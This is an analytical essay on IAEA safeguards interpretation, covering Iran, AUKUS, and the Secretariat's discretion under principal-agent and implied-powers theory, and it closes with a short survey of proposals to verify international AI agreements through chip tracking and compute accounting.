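States that still have the original small quantities protocol have felt clearer pressure, for reasons that have little to do with path analysis. There were thirteen of them in June 2025, although the Board had authorized a revised text in 2005. The original protocol suspends their duty to send the agency an initial report on their nuclear material, and it suspends the agency's right to verify anything there. The agency now draws no safeguards conclusion for these states.

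This is hard to fault as a judgement about evidence, because inspectors who are not allowed to inspect have little basis for a conclusion. But the Secretariat also cites the "significant lapse of time" since the Board's decision, which does not make the evidence any weaker than it was in 2006. That reason looks more like impatience with governments that have not accepted the new text. They are entitled to refuse it, since the revision needs their consent, but they can no longer receive a favourable finding if they keep the old text. Five states amended their original protocols in the year to June 2025, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol.

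### Iran and the stolen archive

While the Secretariat was refining its plans for cooperative states, the argument over third-party information became acute in the case of Iran, for which the Secretariat had not drawn the broader conclusion. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. From 2016 it also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal it made with six powers in 2015.

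*Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) traces the trouble to 2018, when Israeli agents stole an archive of official documents on Iran's past nuclear work from a site in Tehran. The agency asked to visit a location in the city's suburbs, partly because of what the documents contained. Iran agreed, and in February 2019 inspectors took six environmental samples there. The agency's laboratories found particles of processed uranium, which suggested that someone had converted uranium from one chemical form to another. Iran had declared neither the material nor the location.

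Critics had long warned that one government's intelligence service could direct the inspectors, and in this case one did influence where they looked. But the evidence against Iran came from the agency's own samples. A false tip would normally have led to an empty site and clean samples, though it would also have hurt the agency's credibility and tried Iran's patience. The more lasting worry is about which states get reported, since Israel had a strong motive to supply information on Iran and the agency can only follow up the tips it gets.

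By October 2019 Iran had not explained the particles, and the acting Director General called a special Board meeting for 7 November. The United States, European Union members and other Western allies agreed with the Secretariat that the matter was urgent. China asked the Secretariat to be "impartial". Russia opposed pressing Iran for an urgent answer. Iran and Syria, which had no seats on the Board, supported Russia.

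The Secretariat maintained that Iran's safeguards agreement required Iran to explain, regardless of the nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Hibbs traces this position to the Board's February 1992 statement on completeness, which Brazil had denied applied generally. By 2019 the Secretariat treated its reading of the statement as settled, and Hibbs found that many Board members did too.

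In January 2020 the agency asked for access to two more places where it suspected past undeclared work. Iran replied that it did not consider itself obliged to answer allegations about past activities. The dispute was still unresolved when the Board met in June, and Russia's governor set out his country's view in a speech, *Statement by Russian Governor of the IAEA Board of Governors* (Ulyanov, 2020).

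Mikhail Ulyanov conceded that the protocol required Iran to give access without delay, and that even small quantities of old undeclared material were part of the Secretariat's mandate. He objected to the priority the matter had received. The suspected experiments were about 20 years old, he said, and any such work had stopped in 2004. The Board had closed its file on Iran's alleged weapons research in December 2015, and he thought the new requests came close to reopening it. He contrasted thousands of successful verifications in Iran with a single disagreement.

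His argument is somewhat persuasive on risk, because a few grams of uranium from 2003 would not bring anyone nearer to a bomb in 2020. It is weaker on safeguards. If Iran once had material that it never declared, the agency needs to know where that material is now before it can say that the present inventory is complete.

Ulyanov blamed the dispute on "the lack of clear-cut IAEA rules on handling information from third countries". He asked the Secretariat to bring proposals to the Board in September and promised that Russia would offer some too. Berdennikov had made much the same complaint six years earlier.

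The day after his speech the Board voted 25 to 2, with Russia and China against and seven abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate and give prompt access. Iran gave way only in August, when Rafael Grossi, the Director General since December 2019, went to Tehran and negotiated dates for both visits. In a joint statement with Iran, the agency said that, based on the information it then had, it had no further requests to visit undeclared locations. This gave Iran some assurance that the requests would stop for the time being. The inspectors got their samples, but the agreement did not settle how to treat third-party information.

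### Whether a state can suspend modified Code 3.1

The dispute over Code 3.1 is more purely legal. The modified version requires a state to report a new facility when it decides to build it, which can be years earlier than under the old 180-day rule. When Iran revealed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, it said the old rule applied and that it had therefore told the agency early. The agency answered that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

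Iran had accepted the modified code by exchange of letters in 2003. In 2007 it told the agency it was returning to the old version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. It applied the modified code again under the nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, after the parliament passed a law restricting cooperation with the agency. By then Iran described the code as a voluntary measure under the deal and said it could withdraw the measure when the other side broke its promises.

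Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 supports the agency's position. It allows the agency and the state to extend or change the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement", without amending the safeguards agreement itself. Iran accepted the modified code this way. Returning to the old code would be another change, so it would also need the agency's agreement. Paragraph 39 provides no way for one side to suspend an arrangement alone.

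Iran's point about its parliament has some merit. Governments like exchanges of letters because they avoid a domestic ratification that might fail, and a parliament may well resent the country being bound by a letter from its diplomats. But a state can seldom use its own constitutional procedure to escape a commitment its officials made to an outside party, and Iran had acted on the letters for four years before objecting. The claim that the code was only part of the nuclear deal is weaker still, because the letters predate the deal by 12 years.

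In a resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1" and added that Iran's safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". The second statement also responded to a July 2025 law by which Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency after the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites. Grossi had already said that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances, a position the European Union repeated in its *EU Statement* (2025) to the UN General Assembly.

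In the preamble, the Board also relied on Security Council Resolution 1929 of 2010, which required Iran to apply the modified code. Britain, France and Germany had revived that resolution in September 2025 through the nuclear deal's snapback procedure, but Russia regards the revival as void. The argument from paragraph 39 does not depend on whether the revival was valid, and the Board would have done better to keep the two arguments separate.

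The Board's vote is a clear statement by one party to the agreement about what the agreement means, but it does not bind Iran as a court's judgment would. Either Iran or the agency could have asked for arbitration on the narrow question of Code 3.1 at any time since 2007. Each has preferred to keep asserting its own view, so in practice Iran withholds the designs and the agency reports this.

### Findings and votes, 2025 and 2026

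The issue of the 2019 uranium particles took seven years to reach the Security Council. The Secretariat's role, which differed from the Board's, was to investigate and report. Its reports on Iran have used the vocabulary of the State-level concept. For example, the background section of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2024/8)* (2024) is organized around the three generic objectives, which range from detecting diversion of declared material to detecting undeclared activities in the state as a whole.

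In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of the unresolved questions by spring 2025. He responded with the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found that the failures described in that report amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

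The Board made the legal finding, as the Statute requires, but it defined Iran's failures by reference to the Secretariat's report and did not conduct its own inquiry. Governors could reject the Secretariat's account or draw a different conclusion from it, and some voted against the finding. Still, the Secretariat had a good deal of influence over the result because it wrote the only full account of the facts.

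At first the Board left open when it would refer Iran to the Security Council. By its meeting in November 2025, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to those that had been attacked. Four Western governments proposed another resolution. In an odd reversal, the United States said in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) that the Board had to give the Director General "a clear and comprehensive mandate" for verification in Iran, while the Russian Federation (2025) replied that Grossi had asked for no new instructions and that his talks with Iran were making progress.

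In 2013 Russia wanted the Board to control the Secretariat more strictly, and Australia warned against micromanagement. This time Russia told the Board not to interfere with the Director General, though it did not entirely trust him, since it complained in the same statement that his report failed to condemn the attacks. The resolution passed. Governments' views on how much freedom the Secretariat should have seem to depend on whether they expect to win the vote in the Board.

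The Board went further in its June 2026 resolution, reiterating that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, the test in Article 19 of Iran's agreement. The Board also called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to account for its material and give inspectors access, the same wording it had used against North Korea in 1993. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. Findings under Article 19 are exempt from arbitration, so Iran had no legal forum in which to contest this part of the resolution.

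The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reported a vote of 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight abstentions. The referral formally rested on the breach found in June 2025, which concerned the old uranium traces. By the time of the vote, the more pressing problem was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which Iran had held before the attacks and had not accounted for since. Iran's mission complained that the Board had acted "nonconsensually", which is true but has no legal effect, because the Board needs only a simple majority.

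The Security Council decides what happens next, and Russia and China can veto any measure there. So although the Secretariat's reading of Iran's duties has prevailed at every vote in Vienna since 2020, inspectors have not returned to the bombed enrichment plants.

### Submarines and paragraph 14

China accuses the Secretariat of interpreting an agreement on its own authority in the case of naval reactors. The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Navies would also not want inspectors in the reactor compartment. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore allows a state to take material out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity".

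The state has to tell the agency about the activity. It must make clear that it will not use the material in weapons while safeguards do not apply, and that the use does not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes. It must also make an arrangement with the agency that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and keep the agency informed of the amount and kind of material involved. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

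No state had made such an arrangement when Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Under the plan they published in 2023, Australia will buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class with Britain. The reactors will arrive as sealed units, each containing many significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, enough to fuel the vessel for life. Australia has said that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme.

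China objects that paragraph 14 was not meant to cover AUKUS. In its view, the drafters had in mind a state using its own material, while AUKUS involves two nuclear-weapon states transferring weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. China argues that the Secretariat and the three partners have no right to decide between themselves what the paragraph covers. It says all member states should settle that by consensus, in an open process like the committees that negotiated INFCIRC/153 and the Model Additional Protocol.

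Grossi has replied that the existing legal framework provides for naval propulsion and gives the agency a definite role. Paragraph 14 calls for an arrangement between a state and the agency, so the Secretariat is negotiating one with Australia. When the text is ready, he will send it to the Board for "appropriate action".

Grossi has the stronger argument on procedure. The paragraph refers to nuclear material that the agreement requires the state to safeguard, and does not distinguish between domestic and imported material. It also describes a bilateral arrangement, to which the agency should agree "as promptly as possible". A consensus process would allow China, which has only a voluntary offer agreement, to block something that Australia's agreement permits.

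China has a stronger case that the matter concerns everyone. All comprehensive agreements contain the same paragraph 14, and because there is no earlier practice, later applicants will cite the first arrangement as a model. Brazil began talks with the agency in 2022 about its own submarine, under a similar article in its agreement. Brazil enriches its own uranium, so much depends on where the military activity begins. Inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and fuel-making if the activity begins when the fuel enters the reactor, but they will lose sight of it much earlier if it begins at the fuel factory. Paragraph 14 does not settle where the activity begins, and whatever the Secretariat accepts from Australia will influence the answer, even though Australia has no fuel factory.

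Once Australia has fuelled submarines, the broader conclusion that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities will no longer be literally true. The Secretariat will have to either withhold the conclusion from one of its most cooperative states or explain that the wording allows an exception for material under paragraph 14. Explaining the exception is the sensible course, but it would be an interpretation, and critics of the State-level concept could fairly ask who had approved it.

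It is also unclear what the Board will do with the arrangement. "Appropriate action" is as ambiguous as "consideration and action" in the 2013 resolution, and it leaves open whether the Board or the Director General should give the agency's consent. The ambiguity matters more now than in 2013 because the arrangement will take actual nuclear material out of safeguards.

China has tried to keep the question before the IAEA's member states. The IAEA's document list for the 2025 General Conference includes an American communication about a request to add an agenda item on AUKUS, with the title China has used for the subject at the Board since 2021.

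### No safeguards resolution in 2025 or 2026

The General Conference would be the natural place for such arguments, but in 2025 it did not adopt its usual general resolution on safeguards. The 2024 resolution, GC(68)/RES/12, again welcomed the clarifications of 2014 and noted the Secretariat's intention to keep the Board informed about State-level work. In 2025 the Conference adopted resolutions on safety, security and nuclear science, and on safeguards in North Korea and the Middle East. UN General Assembly resolution 80/7, which lists what the Conference did that year, mentions only a statement by the Conference's President under the general safeguards item.

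RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports that Russia's mission in Vienna announced on 18 September 2026, the last day of the General Conference, that delegations had agreed on none of the five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards. The mission called the outcome regrettable and noted that the session had taken about 20 hours less than the previous year's. In an interview quoted in Life.ru's *Постпред Ульянов* (2026), Ulyanov said that this was perhaps not yet a crisis but that the signs were very alarming.

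The European Union said after the 2025 session that the resolutions adopted in 2024 "continue to be in effect". If so, the assurances about the State-level concept still apply, and so does the requirement that a state agree to practical arrangements for measures in the field. The EU's view is reasonable, since a recommendation does not normally lapse just because nobody repeats it.

The 2024 resolution asked the Director General to report to the 2025 session, and the account of the revised procedure, including its figures on inspections, comes from that report. Without a new resolution, the request for reporting lapses. The Secretariat can still report voluntarily, and it had told states that it intended to keep the Board informed. But the reporting commitments that critics won in 2014 depend partly on a yearly resolution that member states can no longer agree on.

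### Russia's position in November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Russia was directing its criticism mainly at Western governments. In Kommersant's interview *«Возможности МАГАТЭ положить конец украинским провокациям ограничены»*, published on 15 November 2026, Ulyanov said that the Western majorities in the Board and the Security Council were playing meaningless political games over Iran instead of working seriously on a settlement. He cited the Board's September demand for access to all Iranian nuclear sites.

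In the same interview, Ulyanov accused Western countries more generally of using safeguards to put pressure on states they disliked, which he said eroded the system's technical basis and impartiality (Shafirko, 2026, *Запад уличили в использовании системы гарантий МАГАТЭ для политического давления*, for the Russian broadcaster Vesti). Russia and like-minded states wanted the procedures for applying safeguards to remain comprehensible and have a sound technical and legal basis. Four days later, Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026) reported the three governments' joint view that only dialogue could resolve the safeguards issues in Iran.

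The demand for objective, comprehensible procedures has hardly changed since 2012, and the revised method for State-level approaches partly meets it. Russia used to want the Board to decide how the Secretariat applied safeguards, but that remedy has fared worse. In September 2026, only China and Niger voted with Russia on the Board.

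## How reinterpretation gives an inspector power

The Board of Governors never voted to stop the State-level concept, even in 2013, when many governments shared Russia's doubts about it. The staff of other international organizations have also come to decide more than some member states think they agreed to. Political scientists and judges have explained in several ways how this happens and when it is lawful, and most of their explanations apply to inspectors.

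### Delegation and slack

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, treats an organization's members as a "principal" and its staff as an "agent" that acts for them. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. They use "agency slack" for independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, when the agent does less work than it should, or slippage, when it moves policy towards its own preferences, as the critics in Vienna were accusing the Secretariat of doing.

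Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is leeway that the principal gives on purpose, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics open. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after the principal sets up its controls. They write that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

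An agent can expand its discretion by reinterpreting its mandate, without the principal deciding to expand it. If the Secretariat reads paragraph 2 of the model agreement as a standing duty to look for undeclared material in every state, it has a larger goal and more means to choose from, even though the text is the same.

The theory fits the IAEA imperfectly, because it is hard to say what the principal wants. The Board counts as a principal under this definition, and a single member government does not, because only the Board can instruct the Secretariat and withdraw the instruction. When the Board's 35 governments disagree, they may have no shared wish for the Secretariat to depart from. Canada and Australia liked State-level approaches and Russia did not, so Russia may have seen slippage where Canada saw the Secretariat doing its job well.

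Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, tried to measure slack in 16 UN bodies, including the IAEA. They could not observe it directly, so they looked for signs that members had reacted to it by hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff. Slack nearly always occurred where management, rather than the member states, controlled hiring and promotion, but that control had to be combined with either wide access for outside groups or both a vague mandate and considerable authority spread among lower departments.

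The IAEA scored low on all four of these features, and the only reaction the researchers found was a budget cut. This is mild evidence against the view that the agency has escaped its members' control. But their main source on the IAEA was a 2012 review of its management, which is a poor guide to how its lawyers read safeguards agreements. Heldt and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure detects slack only after members have punished it. It would therefore miss slack in an organization whose members could not agree on a punishment.

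### Why members defer to the staff

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), object that principal-agent theory has to assume an organization's goals in advance. They trace an organization's power to the nature of bureaucracy instead. Officials have authority because they apply general rules and know things others do not. Both sources of authority work best when officials appear to be neutral technicians carrying out other people's decisions.

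Much of this power consists of classifying things. Staff of the UN refugee agency apply its working definition of a refugee in the field, which affects what happens to thousands of people. Organizations can also change what a familiar word covers. After the UN Security Council classed human rights abuses under apartheid as threats to security, they became grounds for UN involvement in South Africa. In safeguards, the Secretariat decides which path to a weapon is "plausible" and which anomaly is a "concern". In the dispute, it mattered most that the Secretariat classed the State-level concept as a matter of implementation, because that meant no government had to approve it.

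The appearance of neutrality became important over time. In *Legitimacy and international public authority*, a doctoral thesis on the IAEA, Royden argues that the Secretariat's early legitimacy rested mainly on the backing of powerful states, but that state power alone could not sustain it. If that is right, the Secretariat needed to appear neutral in order to work, and the charge of political bias threatened that appearance.

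The Secretariat's expertise adds to its discretion because most governors cannot check its work. A diplomat in Vienna who covers six subjects lacks the knowledge to dispute an estimate of how long a country would need to build an enrichment plant. Barnett and Finnemore add that an organization that makes states more transparent to one another creates a new imbalance of information between itself and all of them. The IAEA holds the nuclear accounts of more than 180 states, while a typical government has detailed knowledge only of its own.

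The Secretariat controls the drafts, so it gets the first choice of what to describe and how to word it. Governments that dislike a passage have to write an alternative and find support for it, often within a few weeks.

Confidentiality shields the Secretariat's interpretations from objection because outsiders have not seen them. A country's regulator and plant operators could consult the old Safeguards Criteria, according to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) in *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture*. The criteria also gave member states a technical basis for discussing how well safeguards worked. Member states do not have the State-level plans, so if an evaluation group begins to count a new kind of factory as a nuclear-related capability, governments will not know and are unlikely to object.

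Time also strengthens the Secretariat's position. Once it has trained its staff in a procedure and written plans for 135 states, the procedure is hard to abandon, and a long practice that nobody opposes may become evidence of what the agreements mean. In 2014 Joyner told a reader of his blog Arms Control Law that critics could do little but point out missteps and hope that a future administration would roll back the excesses. The agency has since changed its Director General, but the State-level approaches are still in use.

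Others besides staff also extend an organization's work in this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that nuclear events changed members' views and took some of the agency's activities well beyond what its 1956 Statute foresaw. Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, finds that the Board, too, is more important in practice than one would conclude from the legal documents.

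### Implied powers

International law allows an organization's powers to grow somewhat through interpretation. In 1948 an armed group killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN Charter did not specify whether the organization could claim compensation for harm to its agents. In its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the International Court of Justice advised that it could. The Court reasoned that an organization has the powers its founding treaty gives it, and also those that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

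Judge Green Hackworth dissented. He thought an implied power had to derive from an express power and be necessary for using it, and he did not find that here. The majority required only that the power be essential to the organization's duties, which is a looser test because duties are usually broader than powers.

The Court went further in *Certain Expenses* in 1962. The Soviet Union and France had refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo because they held that the UN had acted unlawfully. The Soviet Union had also refused to pay for the force in Egypt on the same ground. The Court advised by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organization. The Court presumes that an organization has acted within its powers when its action is appropriate to one of its stated purposes. It also observed that each UN organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

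Together these two opinions favour whoever interprets first, but only within limits. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the organization's field. *Certain Expenses* concerned the General Assembly and the Security Council, which consist of governments, so the IAEA's Board could claim the same presumption more easily than its staff could.

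The doctrine helps the Secretariat most with work it does in Vienna, such as path analysis, which is a sensible way to plan inspections and requires nothing from anyone outside the Secretariat. It does much less to justify a demand on a state, because the state's duties come from its own agreement. The doctrine's reach also depends on how one describes the Secretariat's task, so a broad reading of the duty tends to bring broad powers. For example, studying satellite pictures of the rest of the country is at most useful for checking declared material, but it is close to essential for making sure that the declaration is complete.

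Coppen's *Developing IAEA Safeguards* (2015) considers the State-level concept from an institutional perspective. Mayhew cites it when he describes safeguards as evolving within the Statute, the decisions of the policy-making organs and the roles that parties to the NPT and to nuclear-weapon-free zones have asked the agency to take on. This approach gives more weight to members' collective requests than Joyner does, because he treats each safeguards agreement as a separate bargain. It seems better for judging how the agency organizes its work, while Joyner's seems better for judging what a particular state owes.

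### Seven members and one inspector

A simplified model shows how voting rules affect an inspector's freedom. Seven members, numbered 1 to 7, each prefer the level of intrusiveness that matches their number, and they like other levels less the further those are from it. The inspector sets the level, and the members can then replace it with any other level if enough of them prefer the replacement.

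If four votes can reverse the inspector, only level 4 is safe. Members 1 to 4 all prefer level 4 to level 5, so they have enough votes to reverse an inspector who chooses level 5. At level 4, only three members want more and three want less, so neither group can reverse the inspector. If reversal takes five votes, levels 3 and 5 are also safe, because only four members want more than level 3 and only four want less than level 5. The last column of the table shows the level that an inspector who prefers level 6 can get.

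| Votes needed to reverse | Levels safe from reversal | Level set by an inspector who prefers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 only | 4 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 6 |

In general, if *n* members are spread out like this and reversal takes *q* votes, where *q* is more than half of *n*, the safe levels run from *n* − *q* + 1 to *q*. With 35 governors, a simple majority of 18 would leave only level 18 safe. If reversal took all 35 votes, every level would be safe.

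A habit of consensus therefore protects whoever moves first. Suppose the level is 2 and every change needs all seven members. If the inspector needs permission to go to level 6, members 1, 2 and 3 refuse and the level stays at 2. If the inspector can go to level 6 without asking, members 5, 6 and 7 will block a return to 2. The same voting rule protects the old level in the first case and the new level in the second. The outcome depends on whether the change needed permission, which is why the label "implementation" was worth arguing about.

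The same model shows the value of writing the draft. Suppose the current level is 2 and the inspector needs four members' votes to change it, but the members can only accept or reject the inspector's proposal. The inspector proposes level 5. Member 4 would prefer level 4, but 5 is closer to that than 2 is, so the proposal passes. If the members could amend it, they would settle on 4. IAEA governors can propose amendments, though this is difficult when a long technical document arrives shortly before the meeting.

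Under its formal rules, the Board belongs in the first row of the table, because safeguards questions need only a simple majority. Its preference for consensus moves it towards the last row. But any governor can ask for a vote, as Western governments did over Iran, so the Secretariat is protected only while its opponents would rather put up with its decision than break the custom. It is also unclear whether the critics of 2013 had a majority. If they did not, a less suspicious explanation for the concept's survival is that the Secretariat had chosen a level near the middle.

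The model leaves out several ways of resisting an inspector. Budgets need fresh approval, so a blocking minority can withhold money from an activity that it could not vote down. The Soviet Union kept refusing to pay for peacekeeping after the Court's opinion, and in 1964 and 1965 the General Assembly avoided enforcing the Charter's penalty, which was the loss of the Soviet vote there. States can use appointments in the same way. In an example that Heldt and colleagues also discuss, successive US administrations blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body on the ground that it was making up its own rules. Appointments needed consensus, so one member could prevent them, and by the end of 2019 there were too few judges to hear an appeal.

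An inspected state can also refuse access, which prevents the inspector from applying its chosen level, or it can leave. North Korea gave up its IAEA membership in 1994 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. The model also assumes that all members' preferences fall on a single line and that every member can see the level. Real governments often want strict inspections for rivals and gentle ones for friends, and they cannot see most of the plans.

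### A power that members granted by vote

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, gave their inspectors a new task much more openly. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. A joint body with the UN named those responsible until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

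In June 2018 the United Kingdom and other governments called a special session of the OPCW's members and proposed that OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The members agreed by 82 votes to 24. That was about 77 percent of those voting, above the two-thirds the convention requires when there is no consensus. Russia opposed the decision, arguing that assigning blame belonged to the Security Council and that the OPCW could acquire such a power only if the members amended the convention.

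Russia had a point, because the members read a new task into the convention without changing its text. Their decision was therefore also a reinterpretation. But Russia could have blocked the proposal alone under either procedure it considered proper, since a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the convention and Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The decision's supporters relied instead on the members' general duty to oversee compliance.

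The main difference from the State-level concept is that governments knew what they were deciding, and each had to vote for or against it or abstain. Russia also knew what to contest. It opposed the following year's budget, which included money for the new work, and lost by 99 to 27. In their first report, published in April 2020, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017.

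The vote did not persuade Russia or Syria to accept the findings, and it deepened the division among the members. An organization that voted on every doubtful interpretation would probably do little inspecting. But after this vote, nobody could accuse the staff of taking the power for themselves.

### Readings that shrink an inspector's powers

Members can also use reinterpretation to take powers away. Rockwood saw this as the real danger in the dispute over the State-level concept. She warned that if the critics' reading of comprehensive agreements prevailed, a state without an Additional Protocol could prevent the agency from investigating signs of undeclared material. A later Board could, by a simple majority and without amending any agreement, again limit safeguards to reported material, a restriction the drafters had rejected.

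The seven-member model also applies to an inspector who does too little. When reversal takes all seven votes, an inspector who stays at level 1 is as safe from reversal as one who goes to level 7. Consensus therefore protects neglect too, and Iraq's secret programme showed what twenty years of narrow inspection could miss.

Staff may fall into such neglect without pressure from members. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the devotion to general rules that makes bureaucracies powerful can also lead them to put the rules ahead of their mission. In 2014 the IAEA conceded something similar about inspectors who had concentrated on completing the Safeguards Criteria.

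Complaints are a poor guide to whether inspectors are asking for too much or too little. A government that thinks they are asking for too much will protest at once, but one with something to hide has no reason to object when they ask for too little. Other members may not learn about the gap for years. In 1989, the small number of objections made the IAEA's inspections look very successful, despite gaps that were discovered later.

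Critics also argue that inspectors cannot prove a negative, so they should not try to establish that a state has no undeclared material. According to Rockwood, Hans Blix told the Board in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had none. She answers the critics with the agency's work in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors looked for signs that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, found none, and could say, correctly and with a high degree of confidence, that it had not. The case shows that a broad search can help the state under suspicion, because inspectors who had checked only declared material could not have said anything useful about a secret programme. But the inspectors had wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides, so the case is not evidence of what a comprehensive agreement permits.

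For similar reasons, Heldt and colleagues do not think slack is always an abuse of power. They give the example of the European Central Bank, which went beyond precise instructions during the euro crisis and, they think, helped achieve what governments needed by doing so.

### Telling adaptation from expansion

A fair test of a new reading must be able to catch both kinds of error. The most important question is whether the reading requires the inspected state to do anything it was not already obliged to do. If it does, that state must consent, however large the majority in the organization. The *Certain Expenses* presumption cannot replace that consent, because it concerns what an organization may do, and a safeguards agreement also sets out what a particular state has promised.

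The next test is necessity, which applies to narrow readings as well as broad ones. An inspector that claims an unwritten power should be able to name the assigned task that would be impossible, or nearly so, without it. Members who want to restrict the inspector should be able to explain how it could still do what the agreement requires. A rule against looking for undeclared material fails this test because nobody would check the state's promise to declare everything.

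Members also need to learn of the change early enough, and in enough detail, to object. Otherwise their silence isn't evidence that they agree. The table compares four changes on these points.

| Change | New duties for states | What members knew beforehand | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design information (modified Code 3.1), 1992 | Yes | The new deadline | The Board, then each state by letter |
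| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes, many | The full text, which they negotiated | The Board, then each state that signed |
| Extension of the State-level concept to all comprehensive agreements, 2004–2005 | None on paper | Very little, since the Secretariat announced it after adopting it | Nobody outside the Secretariat |
| Naming those behind chemical attacks, 2018 | Few, as it was mainly a task for the staff | The draft decision | 82 of the 106 states that voted |

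The State-level concept imposed no new duties on states, but the Secretariat introduced it without their consent or adequate notice. The lack of consent would be a serious fault in a new duty, but it is a smaller one in a method of planning. The assurances given in 2014 partly made up for the lack of notice.

Another useful test of a reading is whether its supporters would accept it in a case where it hurt them. Between 2013 and 2025, Russia and Western governments swapped positions on the Board's control of the Secretariat. The swap is a reason to give little weight to what a government says about the Secretariat's independence while a friendly state is under investigation, though it does not prove any particular reading wrong.

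The last test is whether members can undo the change. Undoing it is easier if a new interpretation expires after a few years unless members renew it, since the inspector then has to keep persuading them. In the seven-member model, if renewal takes four votes, the inspector has to offer something that at least four members prefer to the old level. If it takes all seven, any one member can end the arrangement by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with the joint investigation in Syria.

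These tests can conflict. After 1991 the IAEA had good reason to want information about workshops that make centrifuge parts, but states had never promised to provide it. Consent should come first here, even though the inspector will miss things in states that refuse. The inspector can still tell members what it could not check, as the IAEA does for states without a protocol.

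## AI systems as inspectors

No international body yet verifies an agreement about AI, and no treaty uses an AI system to inspect its parties. Researchers have proposed both, and most of the proposals borrow something from the IAEA. An AI system that checked parties' conduct against agreed rules and reported violations would have to decide what those rules mean, much as the Secretariat does. A software update could change those decisions for every party at once.

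### What the proposals borrow from the IAEA

Under many proposals, inspectors would track the chips that train large AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends this approach against critics who think AI is too intangible for an agency like the IAEA. A finished model is only software, but making one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

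*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts nuclear accounting to computing power. A verifier would check that declarations of large-scale computing are both correct and complete, so that no unexplained computing remains for a forbidden project. The framework also keeps the IAEA's division of labour, in which inspectors verify and governments respond to violations. A chip that cannot run forbidden work would be the exception, because it would both verify compliance with a rule and enforce it. Whoever wrote the rule into the chip would be enforcing one reading of it, with no equivalent of the Board between verification and enforcement.

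*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that negotiates safety standards, certifies compliance through devices on the chips and conducts audits when someone contests the result. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for human inspectors, who would report to an Executive Council only what is pertinent to the agreement. It also protects whistleblowers who report concealed chips or undeclared data centres. That protection would settle in the treaty text whether individuals may supply information, a matter Russia has complained about for years in Vienna. But the same article also covers "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", and someone would have to decide what those are.

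*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the nuclear precedent of separate treaties for the inspecting agency, non-proliferation and arms control. An AI agency founded this way would have its powers spread over several texts, like the IAEA, which leaves more room to argue about them.

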